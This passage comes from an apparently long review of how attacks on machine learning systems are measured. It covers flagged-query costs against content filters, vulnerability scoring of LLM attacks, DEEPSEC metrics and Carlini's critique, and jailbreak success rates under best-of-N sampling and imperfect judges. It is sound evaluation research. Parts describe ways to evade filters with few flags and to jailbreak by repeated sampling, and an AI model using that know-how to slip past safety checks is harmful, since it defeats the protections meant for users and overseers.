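The weights serve the same purpose as Lowd and Meek's costs, but they represent the risk of being noticed. The attack changed the model's decision about 95% of the time on three credit data sets and 86% on a fourth. Ballet and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack designed for images. Their attack's perturbations had a plain L2 norm 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's on average, but their weighted norm was smaller on every data set, and on one it was 60% of DeepFool's. Which attack counts as subtler therefore depends on the norm used.

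The experiment doesn't show that a bank would miss the changes. Ballet and colleagues used each feature's correlation with the outcome to stand in for an expert's judgement instead of asking loan officers. They also treated whole-number features as continuous, so some of the successful applications may contain values that no form would accept.

### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers mostly beat machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

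Apruzzese and colleagues then looked at a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. They found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the ones they examined closely used tricks known for decades.

This is decent evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients. The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would leave out any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. A victim also can't easily tell from a malicious page how the attacker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this limit and say they cannot yet prove whether attackers use gradients.

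Attackers who don't compute gradients may still find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack that picks promising changes to a file with gradients and then tries many candidates. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search with randomly chosen candidates. If so, the gradient mainly saves work, and gradient attacks shouldn't be dismissed as a test just because no known incident has involved gradients.

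A bigger gap between research and practice is that attackers face whole systems rather than isolated models. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise object in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, while companies use them inside larger pipelines.

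An attack's success rate against a model can be much higher than its success rate against the whole system. Suppose an attack fools a model half the time, but earlier defenses stop 95% of attempts before they reach it. If the defenses and the model fail independently, only 2.5% of attempts succeed, one-twentieth of the rate measured on the model alone.

### Counting the queries that raise an alarm

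When researchers do report an attack's cost, they usually count queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that queries to a security system differ greatly in price. A social media user can upload hundreds of holiday photos without trouble, but a few images that the filter flags as pornographic may get the account suspended. They propose this formula:

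cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the filter flags, c₀ is the base cost of each query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query.

Existing attacks do little to limit flagged queries. In tests on ImageNet, at least half of each attack's queries landed in the class that the attacker wanted to avoid. This happens because the attacks repeatedly search for the decision boundary between a blocked image and an altered version that gets through. With 1,000 possible positions between the two, a search that halves the interval each time needs about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. An attacker could instead start at the version that gets through and move one step at a time towards the blocked image until the filter flags a query. That takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. Taking large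 steps first and small steps afterwards requires about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

The title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks with the cautious search. The table shows how many queries each needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
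|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, cautious version | over 1 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump, cautious version | over 1 million | about 610 |

OPT is the least efficient of the original attacks by either count, yet its cautious version gets fewer flags than any of them. Whether that is worth a million extra queries depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues use Facebook's and Twitter's published rules to estimate that it costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much. Their ImageNet figures imply that the cautious HopSkipJump is cheaper than the original only if the ratio is at least several thousand, so the choice between the two depends on where in that range the ratio falls.

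The result is clearer for RayS, an L∞ attack tested on 200 images against a commercial filter for sexual content. The original attack needed 225 queries to reach a median distance of 32/255, and the filter flagged 172 of them. The cautious version needed 311 queries, and the filter flagged 79. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so under a similar policy the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the cautious one about 12. A benchmark that counts total queries would rank the original higher, although it needs about twice as many accounts.

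### Time and expertise

Query counts also leave out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, competitors tried to use as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who wanted to start stealing passwords quickly might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

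Research papers rarely record the money or human effort an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

For language models, the natural measure of an attacker's effort is the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, a prompt or setting that gets the model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse. If an expert needs 20 minutes to jailbreak one model and ten hours to jailbreak its successor, the success rate is 100% for both. But the second model takes 30 times as long to break, which may be enough to stop a casual attacker, though not a determined one.

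Meyers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, measures cost in computing time. Its Training Rate and Survival Heuristic uses survival time, which is how long a system works before it fails, to predict when a model will fail under attack, so that developers can reject a vulnerable design early. Meyers found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem, and that this gives them a computational advantage over defenders. Meyers also used a later version of the heuristic that includes real-world cost, and reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without lowering accuracy.

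A developer can weigh survival time directly against the time and money spent on training, but survival time also depends on the machine and the software. A model that takes twice as long as another to answer each query may survive twice as long under the same attack, even if exactly the same inputs fool both.

### Measuring the harm

From a security perspective, both the attacker's cost and the harm done matter. An attacker who gets a cat labelled as a dog has done less harm than one who gets malware into a hospital, but each counts as one success. Errors in a single system can also differ in harm. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one spam message through.

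One way to include harm is to ask how common attacks must be before a defence is worth its side effects. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model makes fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from attackers. The same calculation works for the leading CIFAR-10 defence on RobustBench. Compared with an ordinary model, it is 1.10 percentage points less accurate on clean images and 73.71 points more accurate under attack. If p is the share of inputs that attackers send, the defence pays off when

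p × 73.71 > (1 − p) × 1.10,

which means when p is above about 1.5%. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. Neither accuracy figure settles the choice without an estimate of how often attacks happen and what they cost the victim.

Security teams already have systems for rating the severity of software flaws. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four of them to attacks on language models: the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is the best known, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. They chose 56 attacks of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and attempts to extract training data. Three language models scored every attack, and the researchers averaged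 the scores and checked the models' reasoning.

Many of the scores' components barely varied. One component of CVSS is whether the attacker works over a network, which was true for 55 of the 56 attacks. SSVC includes whether a working example of the attack exists, and 53 had one. DREAD's damage ratings were nearly all between 7 and 9 out of 10. CVSS also rates harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the harm from a chatbot giving someone dangerous instructions doesn't obviously fit any of these. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems can't separate serious attacks from minor ones, and they suggest that new systems take success rates into account.

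The models that scored the attacks may be partly to blame. One gave two attacks identical ratings until the researchers asked it to distinguish them, and another judged the same attacks' effect on confidentiality differently under two scoring systems. Before the study, the researchers tested their method on nine known software flaws that people had already rated. The models' CVSS ratings matched the human ratings on seven flaws, but their SSVC ratings matched fully on only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings. Low variation also isn't always a fault, since similar attacks should get similar scores. Some totals did vary, with the eight prompt injections receiving CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3. The study shows that several standard questions are useless for comparing attacks on language models, but it doesn't show how well human experts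 would score attacks on the rest.

### Why costs are hard to standardise

The main reply to the security view is that costs vary between attackers and over time. An account suspension that would stop a teenager hardly affects a criminal group with thousands of stolen accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves say that the true cost of a query may be hard to estimate and can vary between applications.

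An attack can also become harder or easier while the model stays the same. If Meta restricted accounts after three violations instead of seven, the two attacks on the commercial filter would need about 58 and 27 accounts instead of 25 and 12. Publishing an attack program makes the attack easier, because later attackers can download what the first may have spent weeks writing. An L∞ budget of 8/255, by contrast, does not vary between laboratories or over time.

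Cost measurements are also hard to reproduce. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that real systems are closed to researchers, and that even those who test one can't see what happens inside it. A company can replace its filter without notice, and then nobody can rerun the experiment.

Debenedetti and colleagues' partial answer is to publish the quantities and leave out the prices. If every paper reported total and flagged queries, readers could put in their own values for c₀ and c_flagged. The same would work for computing time if papers also named the hardware. Human effort is harder to handle this way. To compare expert hours, two laboratories would need people of similar skill who had never seen the system, and each person could be measured on it only once.

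## The case for scoring attacks and defences on many properties

Attackers differ in what they need from an adversarial example. An attacker who posts a picture on a website needs it to keep fooling the site's filter after the site compresses the file. If the filter sends doubtful cases to a human moderator, the attacker also needs the model to be confident in its mistake. A success rate and a norm measure neither property, so some researchers report many more properties and let readers pick those that matter for their systems.

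### DEEPSEC's ten attack metrics

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *DEEPSEC*, which presents a software platform of the same name containing 16 attacks and 13 defences. They scored the attacks on ten metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Misclassification ratio | Share of attacked images that the model gets wrong |
| | Confidence in the wrong class | Probability the model gives to its wrong answer |
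| | Confidence in the true class | Probability left on the right answer |
| Imperceptibility | Average Lp distortion | Perturbation norm relative to the image's own norm |
| | Structural similarity | Likeness in brightness, contrast and structure |
| | Perturbation sensitivity distance | Size of the change, weighted by how visible it is |
| Robustness to processing | Noise tolerance | Lead of the wrong class over the runner-up |
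| | Robustness to blur | Share of successes that survive blurring |
| | Robustness to compression | Share of successes that survive compression |
| Computation | Computation cost | Time needed to make one adversarial example |

Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, reuse several of these metrics and give their formulas. Let m be the number of images on which the attack succeeded. Then

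confidence in the wrong class = (1/m) Σ P_wrong(x′),

noise tolerance = (1/m) Σ [P_wrong(x′) − P_next(x′)],

average Lp distortion = (1/m) Σ ‖x′ − x‖ₚ / ‖x‖ₚ,

perturbation sensitivity distance = (1/m) Σ Σⱼ δⱼ / sⱼ.

P_wrong is the probability that the model gives to its wrong answer, and P_next is the highest probability it gives to any other class. In the last formula, δⱼ is the size of the change at pixel j, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the pixels around it.

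Two adversarial examples can have the same confidence but differ in how much noise they tolerate. Suppose a model with ten classes gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.55 on both. For the first, it gives the true class 0.40, so the wrong answer leads by only 0.15, and a little blurring might reverse the result. For the second, it gives each of the nine remaining classes 0.05, so the lead is 0.50. Both images count equally toward the success rate and the average confidence.

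The sensitivity distance gives more weight to changes in smooth areas, such as a clear sky, where people notice noise more easily than in busy areas, such as grass. A change of 0.02 adds 2 to the total where the surrounding pixels have a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.1 where the standard deviation is 0.2.

All four formulas divide by the number of successes, which can penalise a stronger attack. For example, one attack might succeed on only the 100 easiest of 1,000 images, with an average distortion of 1%. A second attack might match it on those 100 and also succeed on the other 900, with an average distortion of 3% on those. The second attack's overall average is 2.8%, so it looks much more visible than the first, although it is at least as good on every image.

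DEEPSEC also has five metrics for a defence's side effects on ordinary images. One is the change in clean accuracy. Two others split that change into the share of images that the defence corrects and the share that it spoils:

change in clean accuracy = share corrected − share spoiled.

A defence that fixes the model's errors on 4% of the images and introduces errors on another 5% lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but it changes whether the model is right on 9% of the images. The last two metrics measure how far the defence shifts the model's confidence and its output probabilities.

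Ling and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested resisted some attacks but none resisted all. Defences that retrained the model usually did better than the rest. L∞ attacks transferred to other models more often than L2 and L0 attacks, though DEEPSEC contained only one L0 attack. Detectors weren't consistently better at catching images with larger perturbations. The paper's most quoted conclusion was that all state-of-the-art defences are "more or less effective" against existing attacks.

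### Predicting what a detector will catch

If extra metrics are useful, they should predict something that a norm alone can't. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with detectors, which are meant to flag adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. They took the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier misclassified, and ran ten kinds of attack in 222 configurations on the rest. This produced 18,062 adversarial examples, all of which fooled the classifier.

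For each one they computed twelve metrics: the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms and eight measures of image quality from research on compression and satellite images. They also recorded whether two well-known detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, caught it. MagNet rebuilds the image and flags it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the input. Feature Squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

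Perturbations with almost the same norms can differ in whether detectors catch them. In one pair of images, both perturbations had an L2 norm of 33.87 and nearly the same L1 and L∞ norms, yet both detectors caught one image and missed the other. These perturbations were extreme, however. The customary L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and an L1 norm of about 1,794 over 3,072 values means that the average value moved by 0.58, more than half the range if values run from 0 to 1.

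Puccetti and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict each detector's response from the metrics alone.

| Metrics given to the random forest | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| L0 only | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| L∞ only | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| L1 only (best single norm) | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Best single quality measure | 85.2% | 88.2% |
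| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight quality measures | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| All twelve | 93.7% | 94.7% |

Most of the gain over a single norm comes from using four norms together. The eight quality measures score only two to three points higher than the four norms, and adding the norms to them makes almost no difference. The scores in every row may also be too high, because all 18,062 examples come from at most 100 photographs, so the training and test sets probably contain many versions of the same picture.

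The random forest's predictions were much less reliable for attacks it had not seen. When Puccetti and colleagues left one kind of attack out of the training data, accuracy on it ranged from 100% for the basic iterative method, a relative of projected gradient descent, to 40.4% and 31.9% for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Random guessing would have done better on that last attack. Puccetti and colleagues infer that it changes images in an unusual way, and propose sorting attacks into groups and testing defences on a representative of each. That could make a test set more varied, but the metrics can't yet replace running a new attack against the detector.

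### A framework with 23 metrics

Guo and colleagues also measure what happens inside the model. Their 23 metrics include accuracy under attack, accuracy on images with blur, snow and other corruptions, the distance to the decision boundary, and how strongly individual neurons react to a perturbation. They argue that researchers who look only at a model's outputs miss weaknesses that later attacks expose.

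Several of the metrics measure neuron coverage, an idea adapted from software testing, where a good test runs more of a program's code. One of them divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into 100 sections. The score is the share of sections, across all neurons, that the test images reach. A high score is supposed to mean that the test explored more of the model's behaviour.

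Other researchers have found little sign that coverage correlates with robustness, as reported in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), retraining a person detector on altered images made it more robust, but using coverage metrics brought no significant further gain. Coverage fell in most of the retrained models and rose in some.

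The boundary distance in Guo and colleagues' framework can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. To compute it, they move an image in a set of random directions until the label changes and keep the shortest distance, with a larger value meaning a stronger model. On ImageNet, their undefended model scored 35.2, higher than three of the four adversarially trained models in the comparison, yet it classified no images correctly under any of the full-access attacks. Random directions rarely include the one that a gradient attack would find. Guo and colleagues recommend the metric for judging resistance to random noise, a purpose it suits better.

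On CIFAR-10, the extra metrics mostly agree with robust accuracy. The defence with the highest AutoAttack score, 50.3%, also has the largest boundary distance. The disagreements are among models that are close on both measures, with AutoAttack scores from 34.5% to 37.7% and boundary distances from 9.0 to 9.3.

Reporting many metrics also gives authors more chances to make mistakes. Guo and colleagues conclude that L∞ attacks are less visible than L1 and L2 attacks on all three of their imperceptibility metrics, but their CIFAR-10 results show the reverse for every model. Against the undefended model, the average distortion was 5.4% for the L∞ attack, 1.9% for the L2 attack and 0.7% for the L1 attack. Each attack had a separate budget, so other budgets could change this order.

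### Carlini's reply to DEEPSEC

Nicholas Carlini criticised DEEPSEC within months, first in public threads on the platform's code page and then in a short paper, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019). In the paper, he calls DEEPSEC's goals laudable but its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". He also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared.

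Ling and colleagues had built adversarial examples on undefended models and replayed them against the defended ones. A defence can survive this kind of attack, called a transfer attack, just by being different from the model the attacker used. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), one of the threads, Carlini compares such a defence to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in a scrambled order. Existing malware would fail on it, but anyone who knew the order could rewrite the malware.

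Guo and colleagues' later results show that transfer attacks can be misleading. When they transferred L∞ examples from another network to their ImageNet models, the undefended model kept 70.6% accuracy, more than any of the four defended models. The same kind of attack, with full access to the undefended model, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The DEEPSEC team replied in the thread that the paper defines the attacker as someone who knows the model but not the defence. They added that an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. Carlini accepted that the results are informative about transfer, but wanted every general claim in the paper to state that limit. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted DEEPSEC as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

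The second dispute was about averaging accuracy across attacks. Ling and colleagues highlighted a simple form of adversarial training because it had the highest average accuracy across all attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini objected that an attacker will use whichever attack works best, and that stronger attacks had already shown this defence to be weaker than Madry and colleagues' version. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy against three attacks and 0% against a fourth averages 67.5%. One that keeps 60% against all four has a lower average, but only it offers any protection against an attacker who can choose among them.

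Even a model's lowest accuracy against any single attack can overstate its robustness. If two attacks each fool the model on 30% of images, with no overlap, its accuracy is 70% against either attack but only 40% against an attacker who tries both. Worst-case accuracy therefore has to be calculated image by image.

The platform's developers defended the average in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They argued that security is relative in practice, since people consider Windows 10 safer than Windows XP even though determined attackers can break both. Carlini agreed that some systems are safer than others but said that worst-case accuracy already measures the difference. That accuracy was about 45% for Madry and colleagues' model and 9% for a defence called PixelDefend, both on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031.

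DEEPSEC also averaged results across different threat models. As Carlini reads it, an average robustness of 60% means that an attacker who picks a norm at random (L∞ half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5%), then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. Nobody attacks like this, and adding more L∞ attacks to the platform would change the average even if the models stayed the same.

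Ling and colleagues made another error by testing each defence only on the images that had fooled the undefended model. The LLC attack takes a single step towards the class that the model considers least likely. ILLC repeats this in many small steps and is much stronger. LLC fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images and ILLC on all 1,000, so the two attacks were scored on different sets of images. Against DEEPSEC's adversarially trained model, LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%.

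| Attack | Images that fooled the undefended model | Share of these that fooled the defended model | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 39% | about 52 |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 |

ILLC thus fooled the defended model on about three times as many images. In an unfinished longer draft of the critique, Carlini points out that readers can't correct the comparison because DEEPSEC gives no results for LLC's other 866 images. The DEEPSEC team replied that the figures were meant to measure defences against images that already fool the original model, and were never success rates. That describes the figures fairly, but it also means they can't be used to rank attacks.

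DEEPSEC also gave no error bars. Carlini ran its version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points (6.8 × √2), so a 15-point gap between two attacks that vary this much could easily be chance.

Some of the perturbation budgets in DEEPSEC were too large to be meaningful. Ling and colleagues used L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual one, and went as high as 0.6 in one test. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey. With 0.6, an attacker can move every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint copy of a different picture. Ling and colleagues explained in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019) that the paper introducing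 the fast gradient sign method had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and that they used the larger values only to see whether detection changed. Carlini replied that a study using a single budget should choose a representative one, and that most recent defence papers used 8/255 or less.

They should have realised something was wrong when an attacker on MNIST did worse with a perturbation budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, since a larger budget can only help. The draft attributes this to the attack, which takes a single large step and can overshoot.

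Finally, DEEPSEC's code had errors. Carlini checked four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC's version of Madry and colleagues' defence used a smaller network, trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and mixed unaltered images into the training.

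### Which objections apply to every scorecard

Most of these faults have little to do with the number of metrics. Ling and colleagues could have corrected the code, lowered the budgets, repeated the runs and attacked each defence directly, and still reported all ten attack metrics. A paper that reports only a success rate can make all the same mistakes. Two years later, Guo and colleagues ran attacks directly on each defended model, and their framework has 23 metrics, compared with 15 in DEEPSEC (ten for attacks and five for defences).

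The objection to averages is harder to answer, because people who read a long scorecard want to know which defence won. Reporting the worst case for each threat model separately would meet Carlini's demand, but it would not produce an overall winner. If the ten metrics were independent, one attack would beat another on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. In practice some metrics are correlated, but in most pairs, each attack would still beat the other on some metrics. An overall ranking then depends on how much weight each metric gets, and readers with different systems will want different weights.

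Carlini also notes that each attack in DEEPSEC was designed to minimise one measure of distortion, while the platform scored it on all of them. An attack that keeps L2 small may have a large L∞ norm simply because it wasn't designed to limit that norm. Similarly, an attack whose images stop working once compressed might do much better if its search included compression. A poor score on a property that the attack wasn't built for is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve. Better evidence would require researchers to adapt every attack to every property. For DEEPSEC's 16 attacks, 13 defences and ten metrics, that would mean up to 2,080 separate tests.

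Reporting properties in separate columns can also hide how they combine. Suppose attack A fools a model on 95% of images, and 30% of those still work after compression. Attack B fools it on 60%, and 80% of those still work. For someone uploading pictures to a site that compresses them, A works 28.5% of the time and B works 48% of the time. The extra metric is worth having because the original success rate alone would favour A. But the useful number is the share of all images that fool the model after compression, which is a success rate with a more realistic test of success.

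## The case for treating attack success rate as a statistical estimate

An attack on an image classifier is easy to score because the label is either right or wrong. A language model writes free text, so a person or another program has to judge whether the attack succeeded. Some researchers therefore treat a language model's attack success rate as an estimate, much as a poll estimates how people will vote. Before comparing two rates, they ask what each one estimates and how far off it might be.

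### Why language models have no norm budget

Image researchers keep the altered picture close to the original so that its correct label doesn't change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that jailbreaks have no such original to compare against. A developer wants the model never to give instructions for building explosives, so any input that produces them is a failure, however little it resembles an ordinary question.

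Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything. The success rate is then the main measure, with no second measure of how much the attacker had to change.

An input can produce bad text without revealing a weakness. For example, a user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it already had the passage. Rando and colleagues say that no universal standard separates such trivial inputs from real attacks.

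In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers also lose a way to check the attack when they move from images to language models. An attack on images should always succeed if its budget is unlimited, so a failure shows a problem with the attack. At the time, automated attacks on language models typically had success rates well below 100%, even with no limit on the input and no defence in place, and people attacking by hand did better, so a low success rate could mean either that the model was safe or that the attack was weak.

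Early studies searched each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and counted any response without one as a success. Most studies now use a second language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues consider this circular because researchers are relying on another language model to define harm. An automated judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If the defence filters responses with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful responses, and the defence gets a near-perfect score.

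### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare jailbreak evaluation to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of trial patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, doctors have to generalise from these patients to others and decide that three-year survival is the right thing to measure. A researcher who reports success rates of 0.65 and 0.40 for two jailbreak methods, and calls the first one better, takes the same two steps.

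The estimand is the true quantity that a measured number is meant to estimate. To define one for jailbreaks, a researcher has to specify three things:

- the goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts stand for;
- the success criterion s, which settles whether a given response to a given request counts as misbehaviour;
- the conditions, which cover what the attacker knows and may do.

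If the attacker gets one response per request, the estimand is

α = the probability that s(response, request) = 1, for a request drawn from the goal distribution.

Nobody can observe α directly. Researchers use a list of n prompts in place of the whole distribution, and a judge J in place of s:

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(responseᵢ, promptᵢ).

The criterion s is like an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the developer's policy. The judge is a cheap substitute whose results may differ from s.

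Chouldechova and colleagues say that two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to estimate) are worth comparing. For example, three-year survival on one drug and two-year survival on another fail this requirement, however many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

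With 50 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus about 14 percentage points. More prompts would narrow the interval, but they would not correct a biased judge or a mismatched comparison. The interval is also valid only if the prompts are a random sample of the goal distribution, and researchers usually write or select them by hand.

### Comparing one try with 392

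The term "attack success rate" is misleading because most papers report the share of goals achieved, however many attempts the attacker made at each one. Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's method sends the same harmful request under 49 settings for how the model picks its words. It collects eight responses under each setting, or 392 in all, and counts the request as a success if the judge rates the highest-scoring response a success.

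Huang and colleagues achieved a success rate of 0.89 with their method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. A rival method scored 0.31, but it got only one response per request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance of success per try | In 50 tries | In 392 tries |
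|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 0.89 therefore describes an attacker who can ask hundreds of times, while 0.31 describes one who gets a single answer. The rival method might still lose a fair comparison, but these figures don't show whether it would. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a way to match the two more closely. The rival method searches for 500 steps before it produces its final prompt, so researchers could collect a response at 392 of those steps and count a success if any response passes.

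They also reran Huang's experiment, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate rose more noticeably too, so the settings themselves may matter more for some models.

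The best-of-49 rate can rise while the single-response rate stays flat because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80. Its success rate is 20% for both one try and 49 tries. A second model has a 20% chance of complying with each request on each try. Its rate for one try is also 20%, but after 49 tries it will almost certainly have complied with all 100. More random settings moved Llama 2 towards the second case.

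Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how often an attacker could succeed without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The prompts came from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues. In that comparison, the best method had a success rate of 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most were below 60%.

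The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't directly comparable. Very random settings can also produce garbled text, which a judge may mistake for a harmful answer. Still, researchers who propose a new method should show that it beats plain repetition with the same judge and the same number of tries. Without that comparison, the method's apparent gain may come entirely from repetition.

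The number of tries can reverse a ranking within one study. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on the same model. The first scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and the second scored 32% with one. With at most five responses per request for each attack, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The first attack also ran fewer separate searches in the five-response test, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

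Papers also differ in how they combine several versions of one attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran many versions of two attacks on 100 prompts against the open model Mistral-7B.

| | First attack (9 versions) | Second attack (36 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all versions | 39.7% | 15.9% |
| Best single version | 69% | 81% |
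| Prompts on which any version worked | 88% | 100% |

Each row is a legitimate estimate for a different attacker. The average applies to an attacker who picks a version at random, the second row to one who knows the best version, and the last row to one who tries them all. The first attack looks stronger on the average, but the second looks stronger on the other two rows. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three, since researchers who publish a best result have usually run the other versions already.

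Statistical models can estimate the success rate after many tries from the rate after a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of tries N is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is smaller when more requests have a chance close to zero. If a is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve that share.

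*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method that uses a beta distribution to predict the success rate for 1,000 tries from 100 samples. The method assumes that every request can eventually succeed, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If a particular request is refused 100 times in a row, we still can't tell whether that assumption is right for it. Some developers now publish measured curves of success against the number of tries, which don't need the assumption within the range they cover.

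### How judge errors change the rate

Up to this point, the argument has assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose it isn't. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Out of all responses, a share α are real successes, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, 1 − α, are failures, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

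expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can look different even when the judge is equally accurate on both. The error rates below follow from the figures in their example.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
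| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

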